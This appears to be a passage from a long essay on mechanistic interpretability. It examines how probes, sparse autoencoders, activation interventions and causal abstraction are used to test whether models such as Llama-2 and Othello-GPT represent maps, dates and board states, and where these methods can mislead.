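where y is a place's true latitude and ȳ is the average latitude of the test places. Perfect predictions score 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. Marseille, Lyon, Paris and Lille lie at about 43.3, 45.8, 48.9 and 50.6 degrees north. If every prediction is off by one degree, or about 111 kilometres, the squared errors add up to 4 and the squared deviations from the average to 31.6, so R² is 0.87.

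The same errors would give a much higher R² on a world map. If the latitudes had a standard deviation of 25 degrees, errors of one degree would give an R² of 0.998, and an R² of 0.91 would allow typical errors of 7.5 degrees, or more than 800 kilometres. Lyon is only 2.5 degrees north of Marseille, so a high R² for the whole world does not show that a model's map places Lyon north of Marseille.

### Places and dates in Llama-2

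In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) used linear probes to find the geographical map in Llama-2. They collected the names of about 40,000 places around the world, 30,000 in the United States and 20,000 in New York City, along with three sets of dated items, namely historical figures, works of entertainment and *New York Times* headlines. They used the Llama-2 and Pythia models as released and fitted only the probes, although Williams describes them as training language models on a tailored dataset. The difference matters because training the models on such a dataset could have created the structure they were looking for.

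They compared linear probes with more flexible ones that had a layer of 256 units between input and output. These are the R² values on held-out items, from a layer 60% of the way through each model:

| Target | Llama-2 7B, linear probe | Llama-2 70B, linear probe | Llama-2 70B, nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City places | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
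| Historical figures, year of death | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books, release date | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headlines, publication date | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The nonlinear probes did hardly any better, so a weighted sum of the activations could recover nearly all the information they found. Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. The Pythia models did much worse, and Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because they were trained on much less text, 300 billion tokens compared with 2 trillion. Asking the model for a place's coordinates made little difference to the scores, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered them.

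Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a probe could produce a good world map from a model that has no map. Suppose the model has a separate direction for each country that indicates only whether a place is in that country. The probe could learn to add 46 degrees of latitude for France, 36 for Japan and so on, and do the same for longitude, which would put every French town in the middle of France. The model would represent which country each place is in, but the probe would have learned where the countries are from the coordinates used to train it.

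To test this, they left out all the places in one country, fitted the probe to the rest and applied it to the missing country. For each place, they measured the "proximity error", the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own predicted position was. Random predictions would give an error of 0.5. For Llama-2 70B, the average error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out. The probes tended to place the missing country in the right direction from the centre of the map but at the wrong distance. For boroughs of New York City, the error rose from 0.262 to 0.433, which is not far from random.

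Gurnee and Tegmark consider this weak evidence that the model has learned spatial features and that the probe has memorised how to convert them into degrees. They acknowledge that the model might instead use a hierarchy of categories. A direction for "western Europe", for example, would help the probe place France even if it had not been trained on any French towns. The probe did better on a similar test with dates. Leaving out a whole century of historical figures raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119. But a missing century lies between two others, so it may be easier to place than a missing country.

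The researcher also decides which structure to look for. *There is a globe in your LLM*, a forum post, describes probes that predict positions on a three-dimensional globe instead of a flat map, and notes that a globe is more useful for thinking about distances. Fiji and Samoa, for example, are close together on a globe but about 350 degrees apart on a longitude scale from −180 to 180. Flat and round coordinates agree well over much of the inhabited world, so a model could support a fairly good linear probe for both. Success with one is therefore not evidence that the model uses that coordinate system rather than the other.

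### Othello-GPT

Language models learn from text that often mentions where places are. Board games allow a cleaner test because a transcript can list the moves without describing the board. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so knowing what is on the board requires following the whole game.

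In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in such transcripts. It had eight layers, with 512 numbers in each activation vector. It received each move as one of 60 tokens, with no information about the rules or which squares are adjacent. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check for memorisation, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without the games that began with it, which are a quarter of all possible games. This copy still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

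They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the 27% to 29% for a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes, with one extra layer, were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer. The same kind of probe was wrong about 25% of the time on the random network, so its accuracy depended largely on the network's training. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly.

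In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the board became linearly decodable when they labelled each disc as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of as black or white. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with the new labels, compared with about 75% with the old ones.

A little algebra explains the difference. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The disc's colour c, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

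c = m × t.

Suppose the network encodes m and t along separate directions, and a linear probe computes αm + βt + γ to recover the colour. The sum must be positive for a black disc, when m and t are both 1 or both −1. Adding the inequalities for these two cases gives 2γ > 0. The sum must be negative for a white disc, when m and t have opposite signs, and adding those two inequalities gives 2γ < 0. No weights can satisfy both conditions. A nonlinear probe can multiply m by t, which is why Li and colleagues' probes worked.

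The new labels are useful because, as *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) explains, whether a move is legal depends only on which discs are the player's own and which are the opponent's. If the network tracks discs this way, it can use the same later computation to find legal moves for both players.

Researchers have repeated the result in several settings. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* reports that the linear probe works even on a single-layer Othello-GPT. In *MetaOthello* (2026), linear probes also worked on networks trained on several versions of the game, though less well than on networks trained on one. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) reports 99.4% accuracy at layer 5 on 1,000 held-out games. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested seven kinds of language model without relying on supervised probes, and also found evidence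 that such models can learn the board's layout.

### Changing the board inside the network

Both probing studies had evidence beyond the probes' accuracy. Li and colleagues adjusted Othello-GPT's activations until the probe decoded a different colour for one square, then ran the rest of the network. They compared the N legal moves on the new board with the network's top N predictions and counted the moves that were missing or wrong. The average was 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 for the predictions made before the adjustment. For boards that no legal game could produce, where the network could not have memorised the right answers, the average was 0.06.

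Nanda and colleagues got a similar result by adding a single vector at each layer:

x′ = x + αp,

where p is the probe's direction for "own", "opponent's" or "empty" at one square, and α sets the size of the change. Changing a disc's owner this way gave 0.10 errors on average, and removing a disc gave 0.02. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes this to show that the linearly represented board causally determines the network's predictions. That is right for many predictions, but the network may not depend on the board for all of them.

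*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account as two steps: the network updates its representation of the board, then uses it to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that this order often fails late in the game. From about move 30, the correct moves could sometimes be decoded at an earlier layer than the complete board. Simpler rules may be enough to find the legal moves when few squares are empty. But altering the board representation still changed the predictions in these positions, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without the intervention. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network may use several mechanisms at once, or make a rough prediction early and refine it with the board later.

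### How a probe can mislead

A flexible probe can learn the task by itself. The Othello board follows from the moves, so a powerful enough probe could compute it from any activations that preserved the list of moves. A later layer can never contain more information about the board than the network's input does, so training can only make that information easier to extract.

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed "control tasks" to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. To check a probe for parts of speech, for example, the researcher gives each word a random label and uses the same label wherever the word occurs. The language model cannot have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them in new sentences must have memorised each word's label. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe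 scored 97% on parts of speech, that would be poor evidence about the model if it also scored 93% on random labels, but much better evidence if it scored only 71% on them.

This control works because the same words appear in training and testing. It would be less useful for Gurnee and Tegmark's places, since memorising random coordinates for some places does not help with others. Their probes could go wrong by learning a general rule for turning countries into coordinates, which is better tested by leaving whole countries out of the probes' training data. For Othello, the network with random weights is an imperfect control, because training may preserve the moves in a form that is easier for a probe to use.

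A probe can also decode a property that the network doesn't use. The probe's score can't reveal this, but a researcher can test for it by changing or removing the property, since the network's output will stay the same if the property is unused. The Othello interventions make it unlikely that the decoded board state is unused.

The evidence was weaker for places and dates in Gurnee and Tegmark's study. They found single neurons in Llama-2 that responded to location or date. Fixing the activation of one at different values changed the decade the model predicted when completing sentences about when a song, film or book was written. When they set a location neuron to zero, the model became worse at some predictions about climates and continents. But they listed only the ten contexts in which the loss increased most, so it is hard to judge how much the neuron affects predictions in general. Yida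 Chen and colleagues later intervened on spatial directions in the activations rather than on single neurons.

Finally, a probe may succeed because some other property goes along with the target. Place names often contain clues to their location, such as the ending "-grad" in parts of eastern Europe. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measures how much such clues explain by training a separate predictor on a simple description of the input. Its score is the "floor". The "ceiling" is the best score that anyone could get from the full input. The share of the gap that the probe recovers is

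U = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

For the world map, the predictor used only counts of two- to four-letter strings in each name and reached an R² of 0.61. With a ceiling of 1, Llama-2 70B's score of 0.911 gives U = (0.911 − 0.61)/(1 − 0.61) = 0.77. The probe therefore recovered most of what the spelling left unexplained. For New York City, the floor was 0.33, and the probes scored 0.22 for the smallest Llama-2 model and 0.36 for the largest. Boroughs and street numbers mentioned in the place names could explain those results without the model having a map of the city.

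With the old Othello labels, black and white, a baseline predictor that knows who placed each disc, but not which discs later changed colour, is right 80% of the time. In Garg's comparison, the linear probe for those labels scored only 74%. With the labels "own" and "opponent's", the linear probe reached 99% against a baseline of 81%, so the network's activations do reflect the changes of colour.

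Researchers can also separate correlated properties by testing the probe on data where the properties are not correlated. Garg re-examined probes that classify statements as true or false. For statements such as "fifty is larger than thirty", the wording alone predicted the answer with 97% to 99% accuracy, so a high score on those statements was not evidence that a probe detected anything beyond wording. But when Garg trained the wording-based predictor on statements about numbers and tested it on Spanish–English translations, it was right only 49% of the time. The published probes reached 97% in the same test, which is good evidence that they detect something more general than wording.

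A baseline is only as informative as its description of the input. One built from letter counts cannot rule out that the model places cities partly by the kind of English people use to write about them. Ruling this out would require a baseline that includes such associations, or a set of places where they are misleading, as they may be for Reno.

Garg also shows why a drop in a probe's score need not mean a worse representation. He trained small transformers to combine the results of several scientific studies, and probed them for the total precision of the evidence. On a new kind of data, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the highest achievable R² also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the new data contained less information about the answer. The share that the probe recovered rose slightly, from 78% to 82%.

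### The linear representation hypothesis

Researchers prefer linear probes partly because a simple probe is less able to learn the task itself, and partly because many expect neural networks to encode information linearly. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three hypotheses about this encoding. The first is that individual neurons carry the information. The second, the linear representation hypothesis, allows the information to lie in any linear subspace of activation space, meaning a line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space. The third, the nonlinear hypothesis, also allows curved or otherwise irregular subsets.

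People often have in mind a stronger version of the linear hypothesis, in which each property has a single direction and the amount of the property is how far the vector extends along it. One reason to expect this is that later layers in a transformer receive the sum of earlier layers' outputs and apply their own weighted sums to it, which can easily pick out a direction. In an early example from word vectors, recounted by Williams, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", as if a single offset stood for the change from male to female. For places and dates, nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones, which also supports the linear hypothesis.

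Days of the week do not fit on a single direction. Monday follows Sunday, so any line that put the days in order would separate these two by the greatest distance. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that in several language models the days lie round a circle instead, and so do the months. If k is the number of the day, a circle has the coordinates

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)).

A linear probe can recover both coordinates but not k. Similarly, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that language models arrange numbers along a helix, a curve shaped like a spring. Sutter and colleagues cite both studies as strong evidence that some concepts are not linearly encoded. But a circle lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace, so the circle of days contradicts only the version of the linear hypothesis that gives each property a single direction.

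Recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sequence one item at a time, provide a clearer counterexample. Róbert Csordás and colleagues found small recurrent networks that distinguished the positions of items in a sequence by the size of their vectors rather than their direction. Items at different positions share the same subspace, so no projection can separate them.

A good score from a linear probe doesn't establish that the arrangement it decodes is flat. If the geographical maps in language models form gently curved sheets, projecting such a sheet onto a plane can still preserve the relative positions of places fairly accurately.

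Whether a representation counts as linear also depends on how researchers describe the target. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes gravity and contains a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly, but it linearly represents squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law. Similarly, the representation of the Othello board was nonlinear under one set of labels and linear under another. If researchers can always blame a failed linear probe on the wrong labels, the linear representation hypothesis becomes very hard to refute. Interventions make the choice of labels less arbitrary, because the better description is the one that predicts how the network's output will change.

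### Finding candidate vehicles without a target

A probe can find only what the researcher has labelled. If Li and colleagues had kept the labels black and white, they might never have found a linear representation of the board, however many probes they trained. Sparse autoencoders look for directions without using labels. They are based on superposition, the idea that a network encodes more properties than it has neurons by using directions that are almost at right angles to one another. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 directions exactly at right angles, but far more that are nearly so. If only a few properties are present at a time, they rarely interfere with one another.

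A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts an activation vector a into a much longer list f, most of whose numbers are zero, and then tries to rebuild a from it:

f = max(0, Ea + e), and â = Df + b.

Here E and D are tables of weights, and e and b are lists of constants. In a common version, training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second rewards using few active entries. Each column of D is a direction that one entry of f adds to the reconstruction, which makes the column a candidate vehicle. To find out what a column might represent, a researcher looks at the inputs that make its entry large. If they are all about the Golden Gate Bridge, she may label the column "Golden Gate Bridge". She didn't choose this target in advance, but the label is still her interpretation, and the same three faults can affect it.

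The directions also depend on choices made before training. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) discusses "feature splitting", in which different settings yield more or fewer directions. A single direction for French cities might become separate directions for ports and inland cities, and there is no agreed basis for preferring one set to the other.

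Even with the same settings, autoencoders can find different directions. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations of a Llama 3 model, changing only the random starting weights. Autoencoders with 131,000 entries shared only about 30% of their directions, though some types of autoencoder were more stable than others. The same year, Patrick Leask and colleagues applied a second autoencoder to the directions that a first had found. It split many of them into parts. A direction for Einstein, for example, became a combination of directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Both results make it doubtful that these methods recover a fixed list of basic parts that the network uses.

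Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues question whether such a list has to exist. Biologists study the same animal as a collection of organs, cells or molecules, and no level is the only correct one. Similarly, a researcher who wants to control a model's output may need a different decomposition from one who wants to explain how it generalises. This makes feature splitting less of a worry, since "French cities" and "French ports" could both be useful divisions. It helps less when two autoencoders of the same size disagree because their random starting weights differed. A direction that appears in only one of them might reflect how that autoencoder was trained rather than how the network works, unless an intervention shows that the network responds to it.

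### Neurons, directions, regions and relations

Suppose a model's activations do reflect that Lyon is north of Marseille. There are several candidates for the vehicle:

- A single neuron might be more active for Lyon than for Marseille.
- Each city's vector might have a component along a latitude direction that involves thousands of neurons.
- Regions of activation space might stand for northern and southern France, with one city's vector in each.
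- The offset from Marseille's vector to Lyon's might stand for the relation between the two cities.

These candidates overlap. A neuron is a direction along one axis of the space, and an offset can have a component along the latitude direction. Gurnee and Tegmark found neurons whose weights resembled their probes' directions, but they regard a single neuron's performance as a lower limit on what the model represents. They expect that a property usually involves many neurons.

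Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that we need not choose one kind of vehicle for the whole network. On his view, transformers carry content both in directions and in distances between activations, and the content stored in a network's weights differs from the content of the vectors that pass through it. He accepts the requirement of exploitation and adds that a network can exploit a relation between vehicles only if it has a suitable operation. A transformer's attention mechanism computes how well one token's vector matches another's, so it can exploit relations between them. A recurrent network that compresses everything into one vector has no such operation.

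For Lyon and Marseille, the vehicles are the two cities' components along the latitude direction. The difference between these components may also be a vehicle if later layers compare them. A probe would find the same latitude direction whether or not later layers make that comparison.

Vehicles may also extend over several layers. Nanda and colleagues could reliably change Othello-GPT's predictions only by altering the board state encoded in its activations at enough layers. Information from earlier layers may survive a change at a later one, or the network may partly reverse the change. The vehicle for a square's state could then be a series of similar directions across the layers rather than a direction at one layer.

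## Testing whether the system uses the structure

Neurons differ slightly in colour. Shea observes that one could perhaps match the neurons in someone's brain with things in that person's surroundings so that the differences in colour correspond to some relation among the things. Nobody would conclude that the colours represent the relation. As Williams explains, it is highly implausible that any process in the brain produces a result that depends on the colour difference between two neurons. Dyeing the neurons without otherwise affecting them would not change the person's behaviour.

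A language model could have a direction that corresponds to latitude but never use it. A probe would still find the direction, and a similarity score might still be high, so researchers need interventions to test whether the model uses it. Williams calls the property these interventions test for "causal sensitivity", and separates it from the further question of whether the system succeeds because its states match something outside it.

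### Single states and relations between states

If a model's later layers make words about snow more likely when a city's vector extends further along the latitude direction, they are responding to one vector at a time. To work out whether Lyon lies north of Marseille by comparing two vectors, the layers would have to respond to the difference between them. Structural theories need evidence that they respond to such differences, because a structural correspondence matches relations with relations. Williams notes that a well-known study of factual recall by Kevin Meng and colleagues traced the effects of changing particular activations but did not examine whether the model was sensitive to relations between activations.

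Philosophers disagree about how much this difference matters. A detector is a state that reliably responds to some condition, as a smoke alarm responds to smoke. William Ramsey argued that calling a detector a representation adds nothing to an account of what triggers it and what it then triggers, whereas a map guides its user by resembling the terrain. Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski defended this distinction in 2017, arguing that resemblance can itself cause success, since a rat would find its way less often if its internal map resembled the maze less closely.

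The thermostat is a problem for those who use this test to separate structural representations from detectors. Its metal strip bends more as the temperature rises, and the device works only while that correspondence holds. If damage made the strip bend less at 25 degrees than at 20, the heating would come on at the wrong times. In 2021, Gregory Nirshberg and Lawrence Shapiro argued that structural representations and detectors differ only in degree. That same year, Marco Facchin argued that some detectors satisfy even the most demanding definition of a structural representation. Since he agrees with Ramsey that detectors merely pass on causal influence, he concludes that satisfying the definition does not make a state a representation.

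Experiments can still test whether the arrangement of a language model's vectors contributes anything beyond what each vector contributes separately. A thermostat's strip has one curvature at a time, and nothing in the thermostat compares two curvatures. But if a language model compares cities' positions, then moving the vectors for Lyon and Marseille the same distance along the latitude direction should not change its answer about which is further north, while moving only one of them far enough should. If the model merely sorted each city into "north" or "south", moving both could change the answer when one of them crossed the boundary. This test would not satisfy Facchin, who could reply that a device for comparing two readings also just passes on causal influence.

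### Moving cities inside a model

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, tested whether GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, uses the geographical information that a probe can decode from it. They trained a probe to predict a city's coordinates from its activation vector h, and then changed the vector in small steps:

h_new = h − ∂L/∂h.

L is the error between the location the probe predicts and a location the researchers choose. Subtracting the gradient ∂L/∂h from h moves the predicted location towards the chosen one, and adding it moves the predicted location away.

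In the main test, GPT-Neo had to complete sentences stating which country a city is in. Chen and colleagues changed the vector for the last token of the city's name at layer 12 and let the remaining layers run. Moving the vector 80 steps towards the true location raised the share of correct answers by only 0.0018, while moving it 80 steps away reduced the share to nearly zero. They suggest that more accurate coordinates hardly helped because the model was already close to the best it could do, whereas removing the information greatly reduced accuracy.

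Some of this asymmetry may come from the method. With a linear probe and a squared error, each step changes the error in proportion to its current size. If a step towards the target shrinks the error by 5% and a step away increases it by 5%, then 80 steps towards the target leave less than 2% of the original error, while 80 steps away multiply it by almost 50. An initial error of five degrees would grow to nearly 250 degrees, which corresponds to no place on Earth. The resulting vector might be so unlike those the model normally produces that later layers would fail for reasons unrelated to geography. In another test, Chen and colleagues compared their changes with random ones and found that the random changes did no harm, but they report no such comparison for sentence completion.

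A more informative test is to move a city to a particular wrong place, because a system that uses the location should then give a particular wrong answer. Chen and colleagues moved GPT-Neo's decoded location for Tokyo to Buenos Aires. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but not by enough to change the answer. These scores came from a classifier that the researchers had trained on GPT-Neo's last layer, not from the model's own predictions. The result shows that the edit affected country-related information in the last layer, but not that GPT-Neo would place Tokyo in Argentina. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether GPT-Neo compares the positions of two cities. The evidence for Othello-GPT is much stronger, because editing a square there made the network's own predictions fit the new board.

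### Adding a country-to-capital vector

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, studied an operation that a language model performs by itself. They gave the 24-layer GPT2-Medium a prompt that stated one country's capital and asked for Poland's. At each layer, they checked which word the model would produce if processing stopped there. From layer 15 to layer 18 the word was "Poland", and at layer 19 it became "Warsaw". The change happened when layer 19's feed-forward network, the part that processes each token's vector separately, added its output vector o to the current vector x.

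To find out whether o works for other countries, they inserted it into strings such as "table mug free China table mug free", in which nothing suggests that the answer should be a capital. They used o in place of the outputs of the feed-forward networks in layers 18 to 23. "Beijing" became the model's top prediction. They then tried the same vector on other countries, and tried vectors for two other tasks:

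| Task | Correct word became the top prediction | No real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 21.3% | about 37% |
| Word to capitalised word | 53.5% | about 4% |
| Present tense to past tense | 7.8% | about 19% |

For countries, the correct capital rose on average from about tenth place to third. Sometimes the vector produced the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the model only weakly associates some less frequently mentioned countries with their capitals. The vector had no real effect on about 20% of US states.

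Williams takes this study as a hint that language models are sensitive to relations between vectors. He speculates that a model might compute the offset from "France" to "Paris" and apply it to "Poland". The experiment shows that the model adds a vector, but not that it obtained the vector by comparing "France" with "Paris".

It is also possible to explain the result without a special offset for each pair. A language model scores possible next words by multiplying its final vector by a table of weights E. If we ignore a rescaling step and the effects of later attention,

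E(x + o) = Ex + Eo.

The term Eo is the same for every country, so it can't favour Beijing for China and Warsaw for Poland. It may just raise the scores of capital cities in general. Any preference for Beijing over Warsaw must then come from Ex, so the vector for "China" must already fit Beijing better than Warsaw. On this explanation, the model uses a relation between a country's vector and the weights for its capital, not between one country's vector and another's.

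The operation is also limited to certain relations and prompts. Merullo and colleagues found it for one-to-one relations, such as that between a country and its capital, but not for the other relations they tried. The results for capitals were weaker in GPT-J, a larger model. When the prompt stated that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, GPT2-Medium's top word changed to "Warsaw" by layer 16 without first passing through "Poland", apparently because attention copied the answer. A model may therefore use a structure when it answers from memory but not when the prompt contains the answer.

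*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) offers one reason why such arithmetic often fails. A model's vector for "boat" encodes that a boat floats, but also that the word begins with "b", is singular and rhymes with "coat". The paper argues that arithmetic on meanings works only within the subspace of activations that encodes meaning. Arithmetic on spelling, such as finding a word's first letter, works much better in a different subspace than on whole vectors. If this is right, the distance between two whole vectors is often the wrong relation to test, because the model may respond only to their distance within one subspace.

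### Comparing a network with an algorithm

Merullo and colleagues found their operation by inspecting the model layer by layer. A more systematic approach, called causal abstraction, is to write down an algorithm and test whether the network's internal states function as the algorithm's variables. Researchers treat the algorithm as a causal model, a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. They then check whether changing a state in the network has the same effect as changing the corresponding variable.

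Their standard example, hierarchical equality, is based on a task that psychologists use to test abstract thought. The input consists of four items, and the answer is true if the first pair and the second pair are alike in being the same or different:

answer = ((first = second) = (third = fourth)).

One algorithm for this task checks the left pair, checks the right pair and compares the two results. For the input A, A, B, C, the left pair matches and the right pair does not, so the answer is false. An interchange intervention takes the value of one variable from a second input and uses it while processing the first:

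| Run of the algorithm | Left pair the same? | Right pair the same? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base input A, A, B, C | True | False | False |
| Source input A, B, C, C | False | True | False |
| Base input, with the left result from the source | False | False | True |

The answer should change to true, although both inputs normally give false, so a network can't pass this test by copying the answer from the source.

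To perform the same operation on a network, the researcher needs an alignment map φ, a reversible function that converts an activation vector into new coordinates. She assigns some of these coordinates to each variable of the algorithm, then proceeds as follows.

1. Run the network on the base input and on the source input, and record the activation vectors h and h′ at the chosen layer.
2. Compute φ(h) and φ(h′).
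3. Replace the coordinates for "left pair the same" in φ(h) with those from φ(h′).
4. Apply φ⁻¹ to turn the edited list back into an activation vector, and run the remaining layers.
5. Compare the network's answer with the algorithm's answer under the same intervention.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these tests in which the two answers agree. Guessing would score about 50% if true and false answers were equally common.

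In the simplest case, the map leaves the activations as they are, and each variable corresponds to a group of neurons. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small hand-built network for numerical inputs. Two of its neurons compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both are zero if the first two inputs are equal, and exactly one is positive otherwise. The pair of neurons therefore corresponds to the variable "left pair the same".

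Trained networks rarely keep an algorithm's variables in separate groups of neurons. In earlier experiments on hierarchical equality, Geiger and colleagues could not find suitable groups in a trained network, but they did find the variables after rotating the activation space. Their method, distributed alignment search, trains the rotation by adjusting the map φ until interchange interventions on the network give the answers the algorithm predicts. This makes the method powerful, but it also means the researchers optimise the map for the same score they use as evidence.

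### When every algorithm fits

Sutter and colleagues studied what happens if φ can be any reversible function. They trained small three-layer networks on hierarchical equality until they were more than 99% accurate. With linear maps, the match with the algorithm that checks both pairs fell substantially at the third layer, which suggests that the network no longer stores the two results there. With a more flexible, nonlinear map, the match was nearly perfect at every layer. Where the network appeared to store the results therefore depended on which maps the researchers allowed.

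They also proved a theorem with five assumptions:

1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all finite texts is.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer discards information about the input.
3. At every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons for the algorithm's variables to fit into it in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
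5. The network gives the correct answer for every input.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm that solves the task has an alignment map under which the network matches the algorithm perfectly. The match holds for all interventions that use values that some input could produce, including values that arise after other such interventions.

The example above gives an idea of why. By the second assumption, each activation vector determines which input produced it, so a sufficiently complicated φ can compute any variable of the algorithm from the vector. It can put "left pair the same" in one coordinate and keep the information about the input A, A, B, C in another. When the researcher changes the first coordinate to false, she may create a combination that no ordinary input produces. The map can assign this combination to any unused activation vector. The third assumption guarantees that some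 vectors make the network answer "true", so the map can be built to use one of them and give the answer that the algorithm requires.

The theorem's fifth assumption excludes networks that fail the task. But Sutter and colleagues found experimentally that such networks can match an algorithm too. They gave Pythia language models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", for which the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. With a nonlinear map, untrained models with random weights reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. The largest model they tested began to solve the task only after about 3,000 steps of training, but their most flexible map gave nearly perfect scores throughout training.

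Random networks can score so well because they usually preserve information about their input. They do not compute which name should come next, but a trained map can recover the names from their activations and compute the next one itself. A high score under a flexible map may therefore reflect what the map has learned rather than what the network does. Probes raise the same problem, and some researchers have adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks for probes to causal abstraction. The scores of random networks provide a similar null baseline.

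### How far the parallel with Newman goes

The alignment-map theorem shows that a suitable network implements any given algorithm for its task under some map. Newman similarly showed that any collection of the right size has a given structure under some relation. In each case, someone constructs the correspondence afterwards to have the required structure. If the map φ can be any reversible function, learning that a network implements a particular algorithm tells us little more than that the network solves the task, keeps its inputs distinct and is large enough.

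The theorem is more surprising than Newman's result because causal abstraction was supposed to avoid this kind of triviality. David Chalmers had answered Putnam's argument about computation by requiring a system's parts to have the right causal relations to one another, which would exclude a mere relabelling of successive states. But the theorem also covers what the network would do under interventions, so causal requirements are not enough if the choice of parts is unrestricted.

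The parallel fails in one respect, which is that an alignment map can be used to change what the network does. Nobody can use the relation "norther than" that we defined for four objects on a desk in this way, since moving the mug has no effect on the key. An alignment map, however strange, specifies changes to activations that do alter the network's output as the algorithm predicts. That might satisfy someone who only wanted to control the network, but it should not satisfy someone who wants to know how the network works without interference, because the map can produce the right output by putting the network into states it would never otherwise enter.

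### Which maps to allow

The theorem no longer applies if only linear maps are allowed. This restriction has some justification, because later layers can easily pick out a linear subspace. In the Pythia experiment, the linear map's score also rose during training roughly as the model learned the task. But the score was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task. Small recurrent networks also sometimes encode information nonlinearly, and researchers couldn't find out whether language models do too if they were allowed only linear maps. Geiger and colleagues know of no variable shown to be encoded nonlinearly in a pretrained large language model, but this supports the restriction only weakly, because most searches have used linear methods.

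Linear maps can also mislead. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described "interpretability illusions", in which changing a subspace alters a network's behaviour by activating a pathway that is normally dormant. Suppose a layer has three neurons and receives a number x. The first neuron copies x but has no effect on the output. The second is always zero. The third also copies x. The output is

y = 2h₂ + h₃,

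so it equals x, and only the third neuron is responsible. Now swap the component along the direction (1, 1, 0) with its value for another input, x′. This adds (x′ − x)/2 to each of the first two neurons. The output becomes

y = 2 × (x′ − x)/2 + x = x′.

The direction (1, 1, 0) carries the number perfectly according to the interchange test. But the first neuron, like hue, has no effect on the output, and the second never varies when the network runs normally. The swap used information from the first neuron to change the second. Other researchers, including Geiger, have replied that such cases may be artefacts of particular ways of evaluating interventions, and that whether they count as illusions depends on how one defines a cause.

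Geiger and colleagues respond to the theorem by distinguishing implementation from explanation. They accept that a network implements any algorithm that matches it under some map, however complicated. In their view, explaining something largely means saying how one could change or control it, and the maps in the theorem provide perfect control in principle. They add that a claim about what a network implements may be true and still explain very little.

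Their own example shows how large this concession is. In it, a circuit for hierarchical equality has two internal components. D₁ checks whether the left pair matches, and D₂ computes the final answer from all four items. The output copies D₂. No component checks the right pair. But the answer is true exactly when the left and right pairs give the same result, so checking whether D₁ equals D₂ recovers the right pair's result. For the input (A, A, B, C), D₁ is true and D₂ is false, so the recovered value is false, which is correct because B and C differ. Under this relabelling, the circuit implements the algorithm that checks both pairs and compares the results.

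D₁ has no effect on the circuit's output. To simulate changing the left result to false, the researcher has to set D₁ to false and replace the rule for D₂ with one that gives "true" when the third and fourth items differ. This means she has rewritten the component that produces the output. If this counts as showing that the circuit uses the left result, a test based on implementation cannot exclude the case that Shea's example was meant to exclude. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge the intuition that the circuit does not really implement the algorithm, but they attribute it to our expectations of a good explanation.

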